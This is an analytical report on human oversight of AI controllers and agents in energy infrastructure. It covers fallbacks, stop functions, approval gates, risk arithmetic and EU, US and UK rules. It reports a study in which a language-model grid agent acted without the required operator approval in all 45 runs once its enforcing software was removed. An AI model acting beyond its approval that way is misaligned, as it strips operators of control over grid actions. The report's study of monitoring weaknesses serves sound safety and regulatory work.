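The cooling systems in Google's data centres were an early case of closed-loop AI with published safeguards. They belong to a consumer of electricity, but they are industrial plant with fans, pumps and temperature limits. Google first used an AI that recommended settings to staff, which cut cooling energy by about 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Staff found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out and asked for a way to get similar savings without the manual work.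 By August 2018 the AI was directly controlling the cooling at several sites.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and sent the data to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperatures. The software then selected the combination predicted to use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints.

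Google listed eight safeguards, and most of them match equipment in the boiler example. The AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence. The remaining actions had to satisfy constraints defined by the operators and then pass a second check by the local control system. The software continuously monitored the constraints and kept the cloud and the site in constant communication. If the AI violated a constraint, the system automatically moved to a neutral state without sudden changes. Operators could override any action or leave AI mode at any time, and conventional rules then took over.

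Google also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings. The savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. These figures and the description of the safeguards come from Google. Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators left AI mode, what exactly the neutral state was, or how well the cooling worked after a transfer.

One operator was amazed that the AI had learned to use winter weather to make the water colder than normal, which saved energy. Another operator might have taken the unusually cold water for a fault and halted the AI. With a good fallback, that mistake would only have wasted some energy, so an operator could halt the AI first and investigate afterwards.

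### AI agents in a gas plant

Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* describes AI that advises operators and leaves control to conventional logic. Emerson sells such systems. In a newer closed-loop case, Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese supplier of control systems, announced in October 2025 that several AI agents were controlling part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This part uses a solvent called amine to remove acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas, and steam then regenerates the amine for reuse. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes this unit as one of the most dynamic and energy-intensive sections of a gas plant.

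The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions lead to the best results. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator of the plant, evaluated their reliability, and then connected them to the existing control system to use that system's safety functions. It introduced them in three phases until they controlled the core process.

Yokogawa reports that the plant uses 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and that operators intervene manually much less often. These are the vendor's initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still in progress. Yokogawa does not explain how an operator stops the agents, which controller takes over or whether anyone has tested stopping them under difficult conditions. Manual interventions may have dropped because the agents control the process well, or because operators stopped checking.

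Generative AI can give users recommendations but is not yet used for closed-loop control, a Yokogawa architect says in Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*.

### When operators lose their screens

An operator who has lost control of the screen cannot use a stop button on it. On 23 December 2015, attackers hacked three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The attack did not involve AI. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, describes how the attackers took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and opened circuit breakers through the companies' own control software. The attackers also corrupted the devices that pass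 commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even from a working screen.

Crews went to the substations, switched them to manual operation and closed the breakers. According to SANS, they restored all service within three to six hours, but companies that rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way. A company with an AI controller therefore needs a selector that works on site without the control room's network, and enough staff who can run the equipment from there.

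### What the 2025 guidance asks for

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies, including some from five other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance covers the use of AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment.

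The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. When an AI changes control logic, the company should build in points where a person can intervene, for example when a reading crosses a threshold or a separate sensor disagrees. Recommendations from less active systems can go through the company's existing process for approving changes. The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings.

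The agencies advise that every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that companies should set performance and safety thresholds below which this happens. Companies should define a known good state so that staff can tell when to restore a system from backup. Emergency procedures should include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. The agencies also want vendor contracts to specify when AI features can be turned off and to give the operator control over this. They suggest asking whether the product works on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud.

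To preserve manual skills, companies should train staff to work without the AI and to check its output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or their own senses. Written procedures should explain what to do when the output is invalid.

These requirements are sensible, but the agencies leave companies to make the difficult decisions about how quickly a fallback should take over, how long it should last and how often staff should practise. Where the AI acts within seconds, a company can keep a human in the loop only by setting limits in advance.

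### How much an operator's response reduces the risk

Safety engineers in the process industries estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk of an accident. If a dangerous fault occurs f times a year, and the safeguard fails with probability h when it occurs, the expected number of accidents a year is

A = f · h

Suppose an AI controller develops a dangerous fault once in ten years, so f is 0.1. The operator gets a warning and has to halt the AI, but fails one time in ten, so h is also 0.1. Then A is 0.01, or one accident in a hundred years, compared with one in ten years without the operator.

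The typical assumption is that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. However, the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026) points out that a person, unlike an automatic system, can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the operator as one part of this safeguard, along with the sensor, the alarm and the equipment through which the operator acts. It credits the simplest class of such safeguards with reducing risk by a factor of up to ten. If the sensor, the alarm and the selector each fail 2% of the time, the whole safeguard, including the operator, fails about 15% of the time, and the hundred years drop to about 65.

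The calculation also assumes that the warning still works when the AI is at fault. Suppose the AI misreads the steam temperature as normal and also generates the high-temperature alarm. The alarm then stays silent because of the same error that makes it necessary, and the operator has no reason to act. If q is the share of dangerous faults that also silence the warning, the formula becomes

A = f · (q + (1 − q) · h)

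| Faults that also silence the warning | Chance that nobody stops the AI | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100 years |
| 1 in 10 | 19% | 53 years |
| Half | 55% | 18 years |
| All | 100% | 10 years |

In the last row, the operator provides no protection, however skilled and attentive they are. Even a modest overlap, with a shared failure in one fault out of ten, nearly doubles the number of accidents.

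In a talk, HSE (2016) said an operator's independence is problematic to implement and demonstrate, because the same person often runs the process and responds when it goes wrong. It also raised the case of an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor. AI can make this dependence harder to see, because two alarms may look separate on the screen even though the same model filters the data for both.

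The one-in-ten figure for answering a clear alarm also may not apply to spotting a plausible but wrong command. The careless reviewer in the earlier example missed 70% of errors. At that rate, the plant would have an accident about every 14 years, hardly better than with no operator.

Counting on the boiler's operator again would be justified if the operator had a separate thermometer with its own alarm, a written procedure for responding to it, and a selector outside the AI. An independent protection system that fails one time in a hundred would reduce the risk much further, to one accident in 10,000 years if the operator's response also works as assumed, or one in 1,000 years if the operator's response doesn't help.

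## Overseeing many devices and AI agents at once

The boiler operator had one AI to watch and one selector to turn. Nobody is in that position with ten thousand home batteries, or in a market where many companies' algorithms trade with each other. One person may be responsible for more devices than they can look at, and when several companies are involved, each may be able to stop only part of the problem.

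### Who can stop the software

Automated bidding software for a large battery forecasts prices, submits offers to the market, and charges or discharges the battery to match the resulting sales. Owners often hire a specialist company, called an optimiser, to run the battery. An aggregator controls thousands of home batteries, car chargers and water heaters over the internet and sells their combined flexibility as a virtual power plant. Utilities use distributed energy resource management systems (DERMS), programs that adjust solar farms, batteries and flexible consumers to keep local circuits within their limits. Trading algorithms buy and sell electricity on an exchange and may not control any equipment.

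The table shows typical arrangements, though contracts and national rules vary.

| System | Who can stop the software | What the grid operator can usually see and command |
|---|---|---|
| Large battery that bids automatically | The owner or its optimiser | Sees the battery's output and can order a change, but cannot halt the software |
| Home devices run as one power plant | The aggregator for the fleet, a resident for a single device | Sees a combined figure or only the effect on local demand; commands go through the aggregator |
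| DERMS | The utility that runs it | The utility's own operators see and command it; operators of the high-voltage grid mostly see the flow at the substation |
| Trading algorithm | The trading company; the exchange can block its orders | Sees the schedules that result from trades and can change plants' output afterwards |

When a grid operator orders a battery to stop charging, the order overrides one action but does not stop the battery's bidding software, which may submit the same bid for the next period. If the software on fifty batteries has the same fault, the operator has to keep sending instructions until the fifty owners, or the one vendor they all use, switch the software off.

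GridOps, a newsletter by a former manager of control-room operators, argued in autumn 2025 that data from small devices reach operators late, in fragments or only through aggregators. Operators see what the devices did, but not whether a price, a local voltage problem or a forecast error caused it. The newsletter also claims that most utilities have no explicit policy on when operators may override devices that act on their own. This is one practitioner's opinion and is not based on a survey. One proposed remedy, attaching a short code to every automatic action to give the reason for it, would be useful in any control room.

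### Supervision by exception

Someone who cannot watch every device can supervise by exception, which means that software handles the ordinary cases and alerts the person to the rest. Research on people who control several robots at once provides a formula for the number of devices one person can handle, called the fan-out:

number of devices = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a device can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. If a battery site can run unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of work, one person can look after 20/2 + 1 = 11 sites. While one site runs unattended, the operator has time to deal with the ten others, so a full round takes 22 minutes.

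Eleven is an upper limit because it leaves no time for telephone calls or for a site that needs 5 minutes instead of 2. If the operator should spend at most 70% of the shift on these sites, the limit falls to seven.

The formula also assumes that the sites need attention one after another. If a heatwave or a faulty update affects all eleven at once, the neglect time drops to zero and, by the formula, one operator can handle only one site. The operator then takes 20 minutes to reach the last site. If damage begins after 6 minutes, the operator can save only three of the eleven.

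The gap is wider for home devices, which rarely need anyone's attention. Suppose an aggregator runs 10,000 home batteries, and each needs 5 minutes of work once in 1,000 days. That is about ten cases and 50 minutes of work a day. By the formula, one person working around the clock could supervise 288,001 batteries. But if a faulty update made 2,000 of the aggregator's batteries charge at the wrong time, correcting them one by one would take that person about 167 hours.

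The aggregator therefore needs a command that acts on the whole fleet, such as one that restores the earlier software version. But this command may depend on the same servers and internet connections as the faulty update, so each battery also needs a safe state that it can enter by itself when valid commands stop arriving. Updating in stages also helps. If the aggregator updates only 100 batteries on the first day, the same fault affects about 20 of them, which means 100 minutes of work.

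A shared cause also makes the fleet's total output harder to predict. If each of n devices typically differs from its forecast by s, and ρ is the correlation between any two devices' errors, the typical error of the total is

s · √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If 10,000 batteries are each off by 1 kilowatt and their errors are independent, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by about 0.1 megawatts. A correlation of only 0.1 between the errors raises this to 3.2 megawatts, and if they all move together, the total is off by 10 megawatts. An operator who has watched the fleet through a mild spring will expect the small error and may be unprepared for the large one when a heatwave makes the errors move together.

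### Trading algorithms and the EU's rules

A trading algorithm can send a wrong order many times before a trader reads the first one. In May 2024, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* added an article on algorithmic trading to REMIT, the EU's regulation against abuse in wholesale energy markets.

*Article 5a Algorithmic trading* (Better Regulation, 2024) requires companies that trade by algorithm to have resilient systems with enough capacity, suitable trading limits and controls that prevent erroneous orders. They must test and monitor these systems and have arrangements for dealing with a failure. They must also notify their national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, that they trade by algorithm. ACER clarified this duty in an open letter, announced in *Revised REMIT brings new obligations for market participants* (ACER, 2024).

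Financial market rules name a stop function, but Article 5a does not. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately on every trading venue they use. Under its chapter *General Organisational Requirements*, compliance staff must understand in general how the algorithms work, and must either have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

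Some energy traders are exempt from these financial rules. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Algorithmic trading in commodity derivatives* points out that companies can therefore face different requirements for the same activity. An exempt energy company would have to infer from the general wording of Article 5a that it needs a way to cancel all its orders at once.

Cancelling orders also does not undo trades. Suppose a battery holds 100 megawatt-hours, and a faulty algorithm has sold 300 for the hour from 6 p.m. and offered another 200. The kill function withdraws the offer, but the company still owes the 300 megawatt-hours already sold. Before 6 p.m., someone at the company has to buy back the 200 megawatt-hours the battery cannot supply, or the grid will be 200 megawatts short for an hour and the grid operator will have to cover it. The fallback for a trading algorithm is therefore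 an on-duty trader with the authority to buy at a loss.

Traders and compliance staff also need a reason to step in. Nord Pool's *REMIT Best Practice* (2026), a voluntary guide by a power exchange and about twenty other organisations, warns that profit-based bonuses can make traders more inclined to manipulate the market. It recommends that compliance staff's pay not depend directly on the trading department's results. It also suggests seating them near the trading desk, where they can learn how trading works and traders can easily ask them questions.

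### When each company's oversight works

Suppose electricity costs £45 per megawatt-hour. Each 100-megawatt battery raises the price by £2 when it charges and lowers it by £2 when it discharges. Every owner charges if the last price was below £50 and otherwise discharges.

With one battery, the price rises to £47 and the battery keeps charging. With ten, the price rises to £65, so all ten discharge. That brings the price down to £25, so all ten charge again. Their combined output swings by 2,000 megawatts from one period to the next, as much as the faulty command to the single large battery in the earlier example.

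Each owner could have tested the rule on its own battery, set sensible limits and trained an operator to halt the software. That operator would see a battery following its rule and staying within its limits. The owners would soon notice that they were buying at £65 and selling at £25, but if only one halted its software, the other nine batteries would keep swinging. Three batteries are enough to sustain the swing, so eight of the ten owners would have to halt theirs to end it. Article 5a would apply to all ten owners, because it requires each company to prevent its systems from contributing to a disorderly market, but no owner would have found the problem by testing its battery alone.

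Real bidding software is more sophisticated than this rule, and real owners use different programs. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in a larger model in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. The players in the model are power producers, which decide how much to generate, and load aggregators, which decide how much demand to serve. RAND calls them "grid operators" in an article for general readers, but none of them runs a control room for the whole grid.

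Each player has its own costs or revenue, and all share a large penalty for any mismatch between generation and consumption. At every step the model picks one player at random, who may change its decision unless a communication fault has cut it off. The player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(T·u(a)) / Σ exp(T·u(a′))

Here u(a) is the player's payoff from the action, and the sum covers every action the player can consider. A higher T makes the player pick the best action more reliably, but bad choices remain possible. If a very bad choice had a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step (an invented figure), it would happen at least once in 63% of runs of 1,000 steps.

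The researchers represented AI as a wider choice of actions. Players without AI could consider only actions close to their current one, while players with AI could consider all of them. In five settings, one, three, six, ten or twelve players of each type had AI. In two others, six players of only one type had it. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting and tracked total welfare, whose best possible value was close to zero.

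| Setting | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| One producer and one aggregator with AI | Rises slowly to about −15,000 |
| Three of each with AI | Rises faster, to about −16,000 |
| Higher numbers with AI | More and more runs fall towards a stable level, about −4.5 million in the baseline |
| Players with AI also limited to nearby actions | Settles at about −970,000 |

The decline came from large mistakes that the other players could not offset. Players moved one at a time and were limited in what they could do, so a producer, for example, could only partly correct an aggregator's error. Players without AI also made mistakes, but these were small enough for the next player to correct. Tapia and colleagues also tested versions in which AI sped up decisions, reduced communication failures or made players more likely to choose the best action. None of these caused a similar decline.

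The evidence is weak. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and the researchers could not exactly reproduce the published model they started from. The text is inconsistent about whether the fast and stable case had three or six AI users of each type. The model cannot represent an overloaded line or a cascading failure, so lower welfare does not mean a blackout. The "AI" is simply a player with more options, not a trained model. Runs also drifted to the poor level in the baseline, where every player had the full choice of actions. The result therefore seems to reflect large, uncorrected moves more than AI as such.

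Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight or keeping AI in non-critical positions. Their simulation has no human overseer, so it cannot show whether oversight would help. It does support limiting the size of each move, which prevented the collapse, although welfare stayed well below that of the best runs.

The battery example shows that good oversight within each company can leave the combined behaviour unsupervised. The simulation makes this somewhat more plausible, but neither is evidence that it has happened on a real grid. The problem arises because each company can halt only its own software and sees only its own share of the effect, while the grid operator sees the total but can't halt any of the software. A grid company could reduce the risk by requiring every battery to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before responding to a price change. In the example, the 2,000-megawatt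 swing would then build at about 200 megawatts a minute, which gives operators time to call the owners.

### AI agents that carry out grid tasks

A language-model agent can turn one request into a chain of steps, so the operator has to supervise several decisions instead of one recommendation. Most published systems work on simulated grids.

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) gives its AI agents wide freedom and describes no step at which a person approves their plans. One agent plans a combination of switching lines, using batteries and cutting demand. Another applies the plan to a copy of the network, and a third checks the result and reverses it if it brings no improvement. The system solved every test case with four of the six language models tried, but only 63% and 44% with the two weakest. The test networks had at most 69 nodes, and the agents could add batteries to them,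 which an operator cannot do in an emergency. The paper presents the system as an exploration, not a finished product. The checking agent would probably have approved the overload of line C, because it tests plans against the limits in its data.

*GridMind* (2025) is closer to an analysis tool. Its agents run contingency analyses with conventional solvers and check that the calculations are valid, then the language model ranks the weak points. An operator who reads only the ranking is therefore relying on the model's judgement, not just the solver's figures. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate project, assesses requests to connect new equipment and approves or rejects them based on limits violated in simulation.

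In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) compared seven earlier systems and found that none of the systems' publications describes mandatory human approval. They note that a system may have a feature its publication leaves out.

In one design, ordinary software sits between the language model and a simulation of the Greek high-voltage grid. The model can only choose tools from a fixed list and take a limited number of steps. Any action with side effects, such as changing the system's state or triggering a notification, needs the operator's approval. Each approval covers only that exact action, works once, and expires after five minutes by default. The software also fills in every number in an answer from the simulation's results, so an invented figure can't reach the operator.

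The software enforced its rules in all 590 runs of the first study, and the main model completed its task in 93.7% of them. The software also enforced its rules in all 1,416 runs of a second study with four models. When the researchers removed the software, the main model acted without approval in all 45 runs that required approval. A company should therefore enforce approval with separate software instead of relying on the model to ask for it.

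Enforced approval ensures that someone approves an action, but not that the action is right. In 3 of 60 ordinary approval tasks, the model proposed an action for one line when the request had named two. At that rate, an operator who handled 20 proposals in a shift would get one wrong proposal on average. A test script approved the proposals in place of an operator, so the results do not show whether a person would have noticed the errors.

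Some errors never reach the approval step because the agent is only providing information. In 11 of 310 runs, the model chose the wrong data or settings, such as a forecast of generation instead of demand. The resulting figure was real and correctly labeled, but it answered a different question. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room simulation to test whether operators catch such errors.

Agents also have more trouble when a task involves several devices. In *PowerBench* (2026), leading language models did reasonably well on tasks about one device but struggled to analyse several together, often after they had already found the evidence they needed. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which covers 41 families of tasks, reports that the cheaper, local or open models that practitioners try first still make substantial errors. A grid company that wants to keep its data on its own computers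 may have to use one of these models.

An agent can also reach a correct answer through a poor procedure. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how the agent used a limited number of checks and whether evidence supports its report. It also uses a hidden program to recalculate whether the agent's proposed remedy is physically valid. A grid company could apply the same tests before using an agent in its control room.

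*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot project by the California grid company CAISO and OATI that uses language models to help process requests for planned maintenance. Because the maintenance is planned, people usually have time to check the result.

The fan-out formula also applies to an operator who supervises several agents. If each agent works for 10 minutes between requests for approval, and a proper check takes 3 minutes, one person can supervise four agents. If the operator approves each request out of habit in 10 seconds, the formula gives 61. A company that measures only how fast its staff approve requests could mistake this increase for a gain in productivity.

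## What regulators require and how oversight can be tested

If a company's operators take ten seconds to approve each request from an AI agent, the company can truthfully tell its regulator that a person approves every action. Whether the regulator must accept that answer depends on where the company operates and what its software does. The European Union has detailed rules on human oversight of AI, but they cover only some of the software used in energy supply and do not apply until 2 December 2027. Elsewhere, regulators have mostly asked companies to list their AI systems or offered voluntary advice.

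### What the EU AI Act demands

Most duties in the AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. The Act splits these duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In a control room, the provider is usually the vendor and the deployer is the grid company or plant owner.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable those people to:

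- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

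Suppose the tool in the line C example were a high-risk system. If the vendor built a "reject" button that only records a comment, the vendor would violate Article 14. If the button worked, but the grid company forbade operators to press it without a manager's consent, the grid company would probably violate Article 26(2), because its operators would lack authority.

Together the two articles cover most of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, and the main gap is incentives. A grid company could train its operators, give them full authority and still rate them on how often they accept the AI's advice. A regulator might argue that this denies them the "necessary support", but neither article mentions pay, targets or blame. The Act also sets no minimum time for an operator to react. It requires only that oversight measures suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

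Providers and deployers must prove compliance mostly through documents. The provider must describe its oversight measures in the technical file, and the deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. For energy supply, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside inspector. Neither article requires a test of whether operators catch errors.

Technical standards could fill this gap, because the Act presumes that a system complies if it follows the official standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026, they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality, and were still developing the rest.

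### Which energy systems are high-risk

Point 2 of the Act's Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating certain infrastructure, including the supply of electricity, gas and heating. Most energy companies therefore need to know what a safety component is.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the failure criterion can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

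In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines with examples. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that the term has a narrow meaning in the draft. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for instance by detecting a situation that may directly lead to physical harm, limiting that harm, or supervising another system that does so. Software that only improves cost or efficiency is not covered.

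The company using the system must also be a "critical entity", one that its government has designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same software can therefore be high-risk at a large, designated grid company but not at a small, undesignated one. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, governments can designate producers, grid companies, suppliers and other market participants. A designated company may keep its status secret from vendors and require high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents.

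The table gives examples from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page that accompanies the draft.

| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drones that guard the perimeter of electricity infrastructure | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data, to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
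| Demand forecast for optimising the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecast of grid imbalances every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm, although errors can affect grid stability |
| Warning to the control room of a likely outage | No | One precaution among several; the operator decides |
| Maintenance forecasts for a gas pipeline | No | Independent safety systems keep working |
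| Patrol robots in a heating plant | No | They detect problems but cannot intervene |

The page classes an AI pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk. It gives no high-risk example for gas or heating, but a similar sensor in a gas network would probably qualify too.

Some of the boundaries are hard to follow. Besides the anomaly detector in the table, the Commission describes one that flags anomalies for the operator to check, and puts it outside the high-risk class because it only enriches the operator's decisions. One product could fit both descriptions. The operator's involvement should not decide how that product is classified. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that, under the draft, human involvement does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk.

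The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. It argues correctly that a false warning does not cause an outage, but a missing warning is more dangerous, as when FirstEnergy's alarms went silent in 2003.

The July amendment could change the answer for such systems. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation, convenience and similar purposes, but any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. A blackout can kill people, as it did in Texas in 2021, so a regulator could argue that an imbalance forecast qualifies if a bad one could cause a blackout. The vendor could reply that reserves and operators can prevent a bad forecast from causing harm. The draft supports the vendor, but it predates the amendment.

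None of the Commission's electricity examples sends commands to grid equipment, so the status of closed-loop control is especially unclear. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function. The Commission likewise compares one of its road examples to an emergency button. An AI that continuously controls a grid's voltage does not fit this description, because the grid needs it to run. It would be odd to exclude the AI for that reason, since its failure could do far more damage than that of a security camera.

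The provider first decides whether its AI system is high-risk, and market surveillance authorities supervise that decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases the classification on the system's intended purpose, as shown in manuals, sales material and technical documents. A provider whose advertising promotes high-risk uses can't avoid the classification by excluding those uses in its terms of service.

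A grid company can also become a provider. If it buys a demand forecast that is not high-risk and connects it to a program that automatically cuts off customers to prevent a collapse, the change in intended purpose may create a high-risk system and give the company the provider's duties. The original vendor must then tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. The vendor has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system, so a grid company should look for that clause before it buys.

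The guidelines were not final when Legal 500 published its article on 20 November 2026. The Florence School of Regulation reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the final version should follow by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When the EU duties start

The duties for high-risk systems in energy supply were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were late. The new date does not depend on when the standards appear.

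Systems already on the market before that date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a system's type and model rather than to each copy. If a vendor sells the first copy of a control program in November 2027, a grid company could install another copy in 2030 without the high-risk duties applying, as long as the design has not changed. The amendment's recital on this exemption does not mention retraining, so companies may disagree about whether retraining a model on new data, without changing its structure, counts as a design change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

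For AI in machinery, the amendment requires the Commission to copy the relevant high-risk requirements, including Article 14 but not Article 26, into the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. If an AI safety component in a turbine falls only under the machinery rules, its manufacturer will have to design it for oversight, but the plant owner may have no duty to assign competent people with the authority to oversee it.

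The law requires little of staff's understanding of AI outside the high-risk class, which is where most forecasting falls, judging by the Commission's examples. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but since July they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A general course on AI would probably meet this duty, even if it didn't cover the model used in the company's control room.

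### Rules outside the EU

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. The order covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* reports that the review will look at how utilities use AI and which types they use, such as machine learning or generative AI. One reason officials gave is that AI in critical infrastructure could fail or be misconfigured. The commission will use the utilities' reports to decide what further regulation it needs.

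Utilities had 60 days to file their first reports, which puts the deadline in mid-November. The press does not yet seem to have covered the filings. Reporting is mandatory, but WXXI News does not mention any requirement that operators understand the AI or be able to stop it.

In October 2026 Connecticut's attorney general and its consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator to open a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the review, if opened, would require details of each AI system, its level of human oversight, the protocols that govern its use and any outside vendors. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reports that the petition cites statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI. When asked for its "level of human oversight", a utility can answer "an operator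 approves every action" even if the operator checks nothing. The regulator would learn more by asking how long approvals take and when an operator last rejected an action.

In May 2025, Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. It recommends clear accountability, risk assessment and suitably skilled staff. The guidance is voluntary, but energy companies must still meet their existing licence conditions when they use AI.

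Nuclear regulators have paid more attention to how much an AI does on its own. The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI sets out provisional levels of autonomy. The levels that involve AI range from software that helps a person decide, to software that decides under human supervision, to software that decides without human intervention. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published principles for AI in nuclear applications, which call for more care as the AI's autonomy and the consequences of failure increase. Neither document is binding, but a plant owner must still satisfy its regulator under the ordinary licensing rules.

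| Regime | Status | Understanding | Authority | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Necessary competence and training | Ability to override and stop; authority for overseers | Technical file and logs |
| EU AI Act, other systems | Binding now | Support for AI literacy, no set level | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| New York order | Binding now | None reported | None reported | Reports on AI use twice a year |
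| Connecticut petition | Request | None reported | Asks for the level of oversight | Asks for details of each system |
| Ofgem guidance | Voluntary | Suitable skills | Clear accountability | Risk assessment |

In North America, NERC's binding standards give operators authority over the grid but do not mention AI. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers fallbacks and manual skills in more detail than most of the regimes in the table, but it is voluntary.

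### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He found that the policies assume people can do this effectively, which research mostly fails to show. People follow wrong advice and override good advice. Green argues that the policies therefore do not provide the protection they promise.

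Green also argues that such policies make a flawed algorithm easier to defend, because an agency can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. Responsibility then moves from the officials who chose the algorithm and the company that built it to the employee who uses it.

The same could happen on a grid. Suppose tests show that an advisory system is often wrong in ice storms. Without an oversight rule, the regulator might tell the company to fix the model or switch it off in winter, but under such a rule the company can reply that a trained operator reviews every recommendation. If that operator catches only 30% of the errors, like the careless reviewer in an earlier example, the rule has helped the company put a poor model into use.

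Green's cases come from government, where an algorithm might estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Unlike a judge, who cannot simulate the defendant's future, a grid operator can often simulate a switching action. Operators also train on simulators and usually find out within minutes or hours whether a line is overloaded. They may well oversee algorithms better than the officials in Green's cases, but a company still has to show that they do.

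Defenders of oversight can reply that a rule can require evidence that people can do the job instead of assuming it. Green largely agrees. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the decision. They would still disagree about rules that demand oversight without evidence, as many current ones do. Green thinks such rules can do harm, while a defender might say that even an untested operator with a working stop button is better than no operator. That is true as long as nobody relaxes another safeguard because the operator is there.

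Nuclear regulation shows that such evidence is practical to gather. The NRC's guidance for reviewing control-room designs, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, calls for applicants to test crews in realistic simulator scenarios and measure whether people and equipment together perform as required. A regulator could ask the same of a grid company that counts its operators as a safeguard against AI errors.

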